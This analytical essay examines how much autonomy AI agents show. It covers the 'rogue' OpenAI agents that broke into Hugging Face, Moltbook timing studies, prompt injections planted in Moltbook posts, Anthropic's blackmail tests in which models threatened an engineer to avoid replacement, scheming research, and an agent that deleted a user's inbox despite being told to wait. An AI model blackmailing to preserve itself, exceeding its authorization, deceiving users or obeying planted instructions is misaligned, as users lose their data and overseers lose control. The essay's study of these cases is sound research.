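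The word "hired" therefore attributed too much to the model. But the headline followed its source closely. OpenAI's short account made the model the subject of every important verb and mentioned neither the suggestion nor the researcher at the keyboard, so a reporter who relied on it could not have included them.

According to the published account, however, nobody scripted the lie, and the model came up with both the reason for concealment and the excuse. Someone who dismissed the whole episode because of the researcher's help would therefore underestimate the model's autonomy. The episode is also out of date as a guide to what agents can do. Agents now use websites without anyone to click for them, so a similar headline today could be literally true.

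### The quarrel over "rogue"

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The computer scientist Cal Newport collected some of the first coverage, including a report in The Hill that some of OpenAI's agents "went rogue". The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carried the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". After OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed further incidents, commentators began to argue about the word "rogue".

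"Rogue" can mean that an agent broke the rules, that it did so for reasons of its own, or that nobody could control it. People who object to the word often object to different meanings.

Some experts object to describing agents as if they had motives. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, who blames the failure on people who built a test that rewarded success, relaxed the usual security controls and underestimated the model. In *Rogue AI*, Furze recounts how the neuroscientist Anil Seth responded to a viral essay in which the OpenAI agents were "giddy with excitement" and "desperately wanted" things. Seth replied that agents neither get giddy nor want things. He is right to object, since no one could tell from a log of commands that an agent was giddy, but his objection doesn't address what the agents did. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology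 at Carnegie Mellon University, told PBS that an agent can go "rogue" without being sentient, because developers train models to follow users' instructions and those instructions can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into things.

Sap and Seth could agree about every event and still disagree about the word "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody dismisses the term as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait, but he still describes agents that escaped containment, carried out "unauthorized actions" and impersonated people. The headline also combines a rejection of the word with the news that increasingly concerned researchers are calling for a slowdown.

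People also disagree about a factual question, whether AI systems do only what they are told. Seth said the agents in Anthropic's case were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", according to Fortune (2026). Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On the other side, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares people who use AI to King Midas, because they ask for what they think they want and may get something that "nobody asked for and nobody wanted", as quoted in Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*.

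These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Mitchell is describing the general task and Bourgon the particular result. OpenAI's testers asked for hacking inside a test, but no one has produced an instruction to hack Hugging Face. "It went rogue" omits that people set the goal, and "it did what it was told" omits that the system chose the means. In the terms used for the four manifestos, this is medium autonomy.

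Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, makes the stronger claim that nobody had forbidden OpenAI's agents to get into Australian and American government databases, as they did when they had trouble collecting data. Higgins takes "rogue" to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited, and argues that nothing known about the incidents suggests the agents did that. Higgins's evidence is mostly a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about an ongoing review of the agents' "use of internet access", but that remark doesn't show what the agents' instructions were.

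The record in the Hugging Face case seems less favorable to this claim, although Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, treats that case the same way and blames poor restrictions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) dislike the word "rogue" just as much, but they report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a team at OpenAI had noticed "disallowed internet access" by an agent as early as May 26. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, wrote that the testers had intended to isolate the agents from one another, and that the agents found "an illicit way to communicate". However, OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work. A company can also disallow something in a policy or a network setting without mentioning it in a prompt, and only the prompts could show whether the agents were given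 the rule.

Higgins is probably right that the controls were inadequate, but the agents could still have broken rules that were poorly enforced. Higgins also writes that AI cannot "take independent actions", but says a few paragraphs later that agents without proper restrictions will attempt their tasks "using whatever means are available", which describes a system that chooses its own means. People who rule out independent action by definition will miss any real cases of it.

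### Does the word let companies off?

The critics worry mainly about accountability, and here their facts are strong. Whatever one calls the agents, people at OpenAI decided to continue the work, and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list what those people knew. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. Another alert in early July showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. The company applied partial fixes and resumed the work on July 7, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later.

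None of this requires denying that the agents chose their means. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport accuses the companies of spectacular negligence and compares them to the owner of a dog that jumps the fence with something dangerous strapped to it. The comparison works only because a dog does things its owner didn't order. If the agents had just followed instructions, OpenAI would face the different and more serious charge of ordering a break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues go too far when they write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". That is true of everything a model produces, so it doesn't help distinguish a break-in that somebody ordered from one that nobody did.

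Evidence that the word "rogue" protects companies is weak. Hou and colleagues found that humanlike wording made no difference to how responsible people held developers. In Joo's experiments, giving an AI a personality reduced the company's blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total of blame. The word doesn't seem to have deterred officials either. By November 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general had all opened inquiries into OpenAI, even though much of the public language around these inquiries used the "rogue" framing, as Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues complain.

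More specifically, they fear that investigators will spend their time on why the model behaved as it did and neglect who approved the restart. That could well happen, but nobody has tested it. Company statements do encourage this focus on the model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The sentence is accurate, but its subject is the agents, and it doesn't mention who gave them access.

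It is hard to avoid describing agents as if they make decisions. Brinsa (2026) opens *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* by mocking a vocabulary in which systems "decide" and agents "go rogue", but in the next paragraph describes a coding agent that ran into a credential problem and "decided on its own to fix it". No person had chosen that step, and "decided" was the obvious verb to convey this.

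### Autonomy in law

Lawmakers face the same difficulty, and their wording matters more because courts have to apply it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to legislation in which tools "make" consequential decisions or perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". Such wording can blur the line between a system's output and a person's decision to act on it. It can also be useless in practice, as when a procurement contract requires a system to "see an apple" instead of specifying the image conditions and the acceptable error rate. Brookings recommends verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems, and would keep "decide" for people and institutions.

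This is good advice for software that scores loan applications, where a bank employee or a written policy turns the score into a refusal. It works less well for agents. An agent that tries one command, fails and picks another isn't classifying or ranking anything for a person to act on, and a rule about when it must stop and ask has to refer somehow to the choices it makes alone. Brookings makes a better recommendation when it says laws should name who sets a system's purpose, who sets its thresholds and who decides how to use its outputs, because a law can do that without settling which verbs should describe the system.

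Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives". The Act's preamble describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The definition separates AI from ordinary software. It covers both a program that ranks job applicants and an agent that runs unsupervised for a week, regardless of who chose the objectives. A regulator can therefore classify something as an AI system under the Act without finding that it decided anything in a particular case.

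California uses a similar definition for a different purpose. Under its law AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability and arguments that somebody else was also at fault.

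Suppose an agent told to tidy a client's records deletes them, and the client sues the firm that ran it. Under AB 316, the firm can't escape liability by proving that nobody ordered the deletion. It can still try to show that no reasonable operator would have foreseen the deletion, or that the client had given the agent the wrong password. The agent's autonomy may be relevant to those arguments, since an unprompted act is usually harder to foresee. AB 316 therefore holds people responsible even when an agent does something it wasn't told to do, and it defines AI systems as varying in their level of autonomy.

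Legislators were ruling out an argument that Air Canada had made before a tribunal in British Columbia in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

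News reports often say Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a person of sorts. The tribunal wrote only that the airline "in effect" suggested the chatbot was a separate entity. This was the tribunal's reading of Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The case is good evidence that the company tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot told a customer, but not that anybody there thought the chatbot had a will of its own. The chatbot also had very little autonomy in the sense that matters here, since it only answered a customer's typed question.

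Other official statements also leave it unclear what officials believe about agents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. He may believe that agents don't act independently, or he may be taking a legal position that lets the commission hold companies responsible whatever their agents do. A legislator who votes to bar the autonomy defense may believe that AI systems act alone, that they never do, or only that defendants will claim they do. Brookings warns that humanlike wording in policy can reinforce the misconception that AI systems act independently of the people behind them, but it offers no interviews or surveys showing what policymakers believe. Surveys of the public can't show this either, because lawmakers have staff, lobbyists and expert witnesses to tell them what an agent is, and nobody has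 measured how much of this advice they believe.

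## Moltbook: how much of the activity was autonomous

Researchers can use Moltbook to partly check claims about agents without seeing their prompts. Its posts are public and timestamped, and researchers have used the timestamps to estimate how often a person was behind them. Many well-known people also publicly stated their first impressions.

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on January 28, 2026. Owners, most of whom used OpenClaw, gave their agents instructions from the site and confirmed ownership with a post on X. The agents then visited the site on a timer. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and that by January 31 the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, announced that humanity was obsolete, and seemed to be inventing a language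 that people couldn't read.

Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI progress outruns human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described it as "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" in recent memory. Futurism reported that the investor Bryan Johnson shared a manifesto titled "Total Purge", which called humans a plague, and that he found it "terrifying". The programmer Simon Willison said the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data. He called the content "complete slop" but also saw it as evidence that agents had become much more powerful.

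### The first corrections

On January 31, 404 Media reported that a flaw in Moltbook's database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post through it. The security company Wiz, which found the flaw independently, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. People could also post as "agents" with a simple web request, because the site had no way to check who or what was posting. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

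The figures don't support that conclusion very well. Most of the 1.5 million agents had never posted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) counted 20,894 that had posted by February 2, which is not much more than one per owner. Registration had no limits, and Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had a single agent register a million accounts. So the ratio of agents to owners shows that the site's claimed population was greatly inflated, but not that the typical owner ran many agents. It also doesn't settle who chose the content, since one person can own 88 agents that all pick their own topics. The flaw shows that people could impersonate agents, but not how many did.

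Some of the most famous posts were fakes or advertisements. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist, according to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists other fakes, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. MIT Technology Review found that a person had written the post Karpathy shared, according to Business Today (2026). Peter Girnus has claimed to be that person, according to Complex, but nobody has confirmed it.

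These checks covered the posts that spread furthest, which marketers and pranksters had the most reason to make, so they are poor evidence about the rest of the site. Some critics generalized from them anyway. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that even posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy", and an industry expert who said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". If the expert meant that a person directs each post, this is underattribution, because an agent on a timer can choose a topic while its owner is asleep. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that comments appeared too quickly for people to have written them all. Its author also had their own agent post on the site, and the agent's comments were much like the others, though the essay warns that a person may have started any especially interesting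 post.

Researchers kept making the opposite error for months. In May, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) still described the site as an "uninfluenced view" of autonomous systems, and in June, *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) said the site's agents interact "without human intervention". *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) more cautiously limits its findings to text that reads as if an agent wrote it, because nobody had verified that the accounts weren't human.

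### Telling a timer from a person

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to estimate how many agents were running by themselves, using only the timing of their posts. Moltbook instructed agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours. At each check, an agent would browse, decide whether to post, and go dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer should post at fairly even intervals, and that a person prompting it whenever they felt like it would make the intervals uneven.

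For every account with at least five posts, Li listed the gaps between one post and the next. Comments didn't count, because an agent can reply at any time when somebody mentions it. Li then calculated the coefficient of variation,

*CoV* = *σ* / *μ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the gaps and *μ* is their mean. Dividing by the mean puts agents with fast and slow timers on the same scale.

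Suppose the gaps between an agent's posts are 4, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours. The mean is 4.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a score of about 0.03. If the gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 20 hours, the mean is 5.1, the standard deviation is about 8.6 and the score is about 1.7. An owner who prompted four posts within half an hour and a fifth the next day would produce the second pattern.

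Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Of 55,932 accounts, only 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Among these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear.

### What else makes timing irregular

The method works only if timers produce even gaps and people produce uneven ones. This assumption fails in the following invented examples.

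| Pattern of posts | What triggers each post | Score | Li's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wakes every four hours and posts every time | Timer | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent wakes every four hours and posts on a random quarter of occasions | Timer | 0.9 | Unclear |
| An agent posts every four hours for a day before and a day after a 44-hour outage | Timer | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| An agent posts every four hours for two days, then every half hour for two days | Timer | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
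| An agent posts every half hour from nine to five, on a laptop that is off overnight | Timer | 2.6 | Human-influenced |
| An owner orders one post every morning at nine | Person | 0 | Autonomous |

An agent that is selective about when to post scores worse than one that posts mechanically. If an agent posts at random on a fraction *q* of its wakings, its score approaches √(1 − *q*), so it has to post on more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. The score therefore penalizes the kind of decision that makes an agent more autonomous than a scheduled script.

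Moltbook went offline for about two days at the start of February. On February 5 it began instructing agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). Both events fall within the fourteen days Li studied. Li describes leaving out gaps shorter than a second but mentions no correction for either event.

The results depend heavily on the period measured. When Li used shorter windows, 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous just after the restart and 39.3% did from February 7 to 10, compared with 15.3% overall. Li takes the difference to mean that longer observation reveals human interference. But the outage may also explain it, because a gap in the middle of an agent's record would make the agent look less regular over two weeks than over three days.

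Daily activity patterns are also ambiguous evidence of autonomy. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) report that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and infer that people ran most agents interactively. Some people probably did, but unprompted agents on their owners' laptops would follow the same hours, because they can run only while the laptops are on.

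Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the 100 busiest accounts that were still active in early March, and 99 of them had irregular timing. Yet their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the most active account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person can type. This shows that software can have very irregular timing without anyone at the keyboard, though it isn't an exact test of Li's classes, because the study included comments and counted any score of 0.7 or more as irregular. Much of the activity probably came from simple scripts sending posts in batches, which have even less autonomy than an agent that a person prompts now and then.

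### The attempts to confirm the method

Li had no posts of known origin to check the timing classes against, so the classes needed some other confirmation. In the abstract of the first version, from February 7, Li stated that timing agreed with independent signs of human involvement in the accounts' content and ownership. In the second version, with more data, Li no longer found this agreement. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was only 0.04 for timing and content, and also 0.04 for timing and ownership.

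Li argues that these signals capture different kinds of human influence. That is possible, since an owner can have an agent advertise a cryptocurrency on a regular schedule. But signals unrelated to timing can't be used to confirm what timing means. Li accepts this and relies mainly on the outage.

Moltbook reset every agent's access key before it came back on February 3, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, as the method would predict.

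Every agent needed a person to reconnect it after the outage, so an early return shows that the owner was watching the site closely, whether or not the agent then chose its own topics. An early return may also make an account's posting look irregular, because an account that posted shortly before and shortly after the outage has one very long gap among the short ones.

The paper's account of the outage is also inconsistent. The 36.9% used for comparison doesn't match the 54.8% in the main results. In one passage, the timer-driven agents come back before the human-operated ones and need no reconnection. The stated start and end times, January 31 at 17:35 and February 3 at 13:25, are about 68 hours apart, not the 44 that Li reports. Another passage puts the start on February 1, which would fit 44 hours, but the analysis of content before and after the outage uses the January date. Li wrote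 the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Where the viral themes began

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Li identified the first account to raise each theme by searching for keywords. The first accounts to discuss consciousness, discuss Crustafarianism and promote cryptocurrency had irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear range, with a score of 0.88. The accounts that introduced "my human", a phrase agents used for their owners, and the talk of a secret language couldn't be classified from their timing.

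This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the originators could be classified and clearly autonomous accounts were uncommon. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no clearly autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The first post to use a keyword also may not have started the trend. Li's keywords for consciousness include "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

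Li classes the anti-human theme as human-driven because it fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% afterwards. But all six themes became less common, including "my human", which fell almost fourfold. Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Of the 629 agents in Li's early data that looked autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later period. A theme could therefore have become less common because the agents that posted about it had stopped posting, even if no person had written those posts.

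Li nevertheless states as fact that a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness. The timing of a post can show at most who triggered it, which is only one of the four questions we need to answer to judge how autonomous an action was. If an owner typed "go and post something on Moltbook" and the agent came up with a religion by itself, the timing would be irregular even though the agent chose the subject.

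An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be carrying out a persona that somebody wrote. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) placed agents on Moltbook with different instruction files. One file, called Maverick, gave the agent "FULL autonomy" and told it to take positions, start conversations and not wait for human input. If it ran on a steady timer, this agent would pass Li's test, even though a person had told it to be bold. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares Moltbook agents in general to programmable personas, because their owners' files set their beliefs and topics. The comparison fits agents with detailed files better than those with vague ones.

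Owners can help show how much of the activity was autonomous. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) interviewed them about how they instructed their agents and whether this had changed. It also asked agents what they decided for themselves, but their answers are hard to check without their prompts.

Li's analysis still supports the conclusions that people were clearly involved in a lot of the activity and that none of the famous themes is good evidence of agents acting alone. However, 54.8% isn't a reliable estimate of how many agents had a person choosing their posts, nor is 15.3% a reliable estimate of how many did not.

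### How the agents treated people and each other

The hostile posts were also unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues used keywords to classify 137,485 posts from the site's first nine days. They counted 13,644 as pro-human and 646 as anti-human, a ratio of 21 to 1, while about nine in ten posts were neither. They describe the anti-human content as often satirical. Keywords are a crude measure of attitude, and Moltbook's suggestion to write about helping "your human" may have inflated the pro-human count, but someone who knew only the manifestos would still have had a badly distorted picture of the site.

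Sorting the site by popularity would have been more misleading, because high scores were little guide to what ordinary agents liked. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, and the next three urged agents toward awakening or autonomy. Those three came from accounts named SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, which Li identifies as part of a bot farm. These accounts and a fourth wrote 32% of the comments in Li's early data, almost all on February 5. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Another post included working code for casting many votes at once.

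Some agents answered other agents' posts, but at least half of those in Zhang and colleagues' data never replied to anyone. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments through March 9. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, but 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they were answering. Replies went both ways in only 3.3% of the pairs that interacted. Zhang and colleagues found 4.1% and Li about 1%, while comparable figures for human networks run from about 20% to 60%. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether this was social activity at all or "an as-if performance".

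Some of the activity originated with Moltbook's staff, who wrote instructions that the agents downloaded and followed. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to see what happened when these instructions changed. After Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. After it told agents around March 1 not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, and only four days of data followed the March revision. But the drop after the first-day limit is too large and sudden to dismiss. The early flood of posts, which could be taken for enthusiasm, came partly from agents following instructions.

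Other habits stayed the same through every revision, such as the agents' flattering tone and their tendency to describe themselves as helpful assistants. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these to the underlying models. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents posted more after receiving upvotes and drifted away from their stated personas, which suggests that persona files didn't determine everything they did. But an owner pleased with the upvotes could have asked the agent to post more.

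Astral Codex Ten's follow-up essay, *Moltbook*, proposes a more practical test: whether what agents write changes what they do elsewhere. If an agent's new religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, one can check whether it stops using them that day. If it keeps using them, it has only written about a religion, but if it stops, it has let something it read or wrote on Moltbook override its owner's wishes. That would matter whether a person or the agent thought of the religion.

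### Leaked keys and planted instructions

Researchers cited by Fortune (2026) thought Moltbook's security was a more serious problem than its inflated claims of autonomy. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. The site's open database exposed access keys for 1.5 million agents and about 35,000 email addresses. Wiz could also read 4,060 of the agents' private conversations, although Karpathy had marveled that agents were discussing how to speak privately. Some of these conversations contained working credentials for other services. After Moltbook closed the first hole, Wiz could still rewrite a live post. Moltbook fixed the remaining problems about three hours after Wiz first got in touch.

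Being able to rewrite posts was dangerous because agents read them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it. Zhang and colleagues describe a post with a hidden comment that asked agents to reply with the word "pineapple" and their username, apparently to find out which ones would obey. A real attacker could ask for a password instead. The researchers' pattern search flagged 15,915 attacks of all kinds, about 4% of all content. Among the replies to attack posts, 4.9% complied, 7.5% warned or reported, and 17% treated the post as an interesting philosophical question.

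Security researchers showed that this could work on a larger scale. The Decoder reports that they wrote posts designed to appeal to agents, promoted the posts from several accounts, and got hundreds of agents to fetch material from outside the site. Moltbook's design created a similar risk, because agents regularly downloaded a checklist from its server and followed it. Anyone who took over that file could have given orders to all of them at once.

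Instructions planted in posts also make autonomy harder to judge. If an agent woke on its timer, read a post telling it to publish its owner's password, and did so, Li's method would class it as autonomous because its timing was regular. The goal would have come from a stranger who never had access to the agent, but an observer might take the leak for rebellion, and a skeptic might assume the owner had ordered it.

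## When agents did more than they were told

Hardly anyone could read the prompts behind Moltbook's posts, so the site offers few clear cases of an agent going beyond its instructions. Laboratory tests, where the researchers wrote the prompts, and incidents where a user or operator has described the task are more useful. In each case we need to separate what people told the agent to do, what it did that nobody had asked for, and what remains unknown.

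### The blackmail scenarios

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read invented emails indicating that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. According to Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs even when the replacement shared its values, and more often when the replacement did not.

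Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. Willison reproduces the blackmail rates for five of them: 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. None of the five is still a frontier model. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that models in these fictional scenarios also lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal company secrets.

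The scenario supplied much of what the models needed. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes one model's reasoning from a later run, in which it works out that an AI called Alex will be wiped at 5 pm and that only one man, Kyle Johnson, can prevent it. The model writes, "My goal is to achieve practical results and business success." It decides that Johnson's private life is "a lever" and sends an anonymous email giving him 30 minutes to cancel the wipe.

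The model's stated goal is nearly word for word one that researchers put in the prompt for this scenario. The researchers also invented the deadline, the affair and the one person who could help, but they didn't tell the model to threaten anybody. Concluding that the AI simply wanted to live, or that it did as it was told, leaves out part of what happened.

We can't tell from these rates how often a model would blackmail someone if it had another option. Anthropic wrote that models did such things when that was "the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals".

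### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Stories like this persuaded many people that apes could form sentences. Then Herb Terrace, who was running a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, recorded the sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

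Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) think research on AI "scheming" has similar weaknesses. By scheming they mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want. They object that the research relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had beliefs and desires.

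Summerfield and colleagues criticize a study in which researchers told a model to answer certain dangerous questions wrongly. The model did so, and the researchers warned that models might hide their abilities from testers. That experiment can't rule out the more ordinary explanation that models tend to follow instructions. Another study reported that models hacked a chess game to beat a stronger opponent. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but they object that the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks.

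Critics object that the blackmail study ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It therefore shows that models are capable of blackmail, but reveals little about how inclined they are to do it when nobody has arranged the situation to encourage it. A useful check would be to run a similar test with a harmless cover story. A model that has to recommend one dessert might waver after learning that another is better. If it wavered in the same way over an order to shut down, researchers might report that it was resisting shutdown.

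Researchers who build such tests accept much of this, especially the need for controls when measuring propensity. One who worked on the blackmail study has replied that it was a stress test, and that its published account made clear that the setup was artificial. Researchers use a stress test to look for exceptions to a claim such as "this model always follows its rules", and a single exception refutes the claim, however contrived the situation. That is a good reason to run the test, but not to read 96% as a forecast of how office agents will behave.

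The same researcher defends describing models in terms of beliefs and goals. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals nothing about the actor's own wishes. The researcher replies that people mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character will try to do. The analogy is also limited when the model has tools, because an agent playing a blackmailer, unlike an actor on stage, can send a real email.

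### Adding controls and looking outside the laboratory

An experiment from November 2026 added one of the missing controls by varying the model's goal in the blackmail scenario. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs when it had no stated goal, and in 23 of 60 when its standing instructions told it to pursue business success and worry less about ethics. Goals about deploying AI quickly or developing it safely did not raise the rate.

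On the log-odds scale that Walker and colleagues used, the increase from 11 to 23 is about 1, half of what they assumed for an assigned essay. So the goal mattered, though 60 runs per condition isn't many. The model mattered too. Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, blackmailed in only 1 of 400 runs, although it may have been less able to work out how the affair could be useful.

The 11 cases of blackmail without a stated goal come closest to an agent setting its own goal. The emails mentioned the wipe, but the researchers had given the model no goal that the wipe would block. Even so, the story contained a threat, a secret and one person who could help, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might just have continued the plot.

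In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for similar behavior outside the laboratory, in 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents related to scheming, ranging from a single action against the user's intentions to deliberate deception. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so increased interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Nobody knows how many runs produced those transcripts, so increased use of agents might explain it.

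The collection is good evidence that agents sometimes disregard orders and mislead users in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do so, because people tend to post what surprised them, and of who set the goal in any one incident, because a screenshot may leave out the standing instructions.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In one widely reported case, we know what the user asked for. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, was using an OpenClaw agent to archive old email. Tom's Hardware reports that she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting the inbox. She twice told it to stop, in different words, but it carried on. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

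Yue had good reason to trust the agent. *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* (Daily Star) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) suggests that her real inbox was so much larger that the software lost her rule when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory.

If so, the surrounding software had removed the rule, and the model didn't decide to disobey a rule in its text. We also don't know whether Yue's orders to stop reached the model while it was deleting. When she asked about it afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence that the rule was in the model's text during the deletion, because a model that has just been reminded of a rule can easily write such a reply either way.

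Either way, Yue gave OpenClaw the goal of a tidier inbox and asked for suggestions, but it deleted emails without being told to. Calling it a tool that did as its user said would be underattribution, even if the cause turns out to be a mundane memory failure.

### One run in five

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep in situations like Yue's. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks, each specifying the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply there from the user's account has overstepped, even if it also finds the right fix.

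The design avoids a major problem with the blackmail scenarios, because an agent could always finish the job without overstepping. It could also ask a simulated user questions, and the user would refuse any unauthorized step it proposed. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three scaffolds, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Another AI model judged whether agents had overstepped, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with it on 97.

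More reasoning didn't reduce overstepping overall. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The scaffold made a difference for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one scaffold and 18.9% in another, so even this measurement doesn't separate the model's own tendencies from the scaffold's effects.

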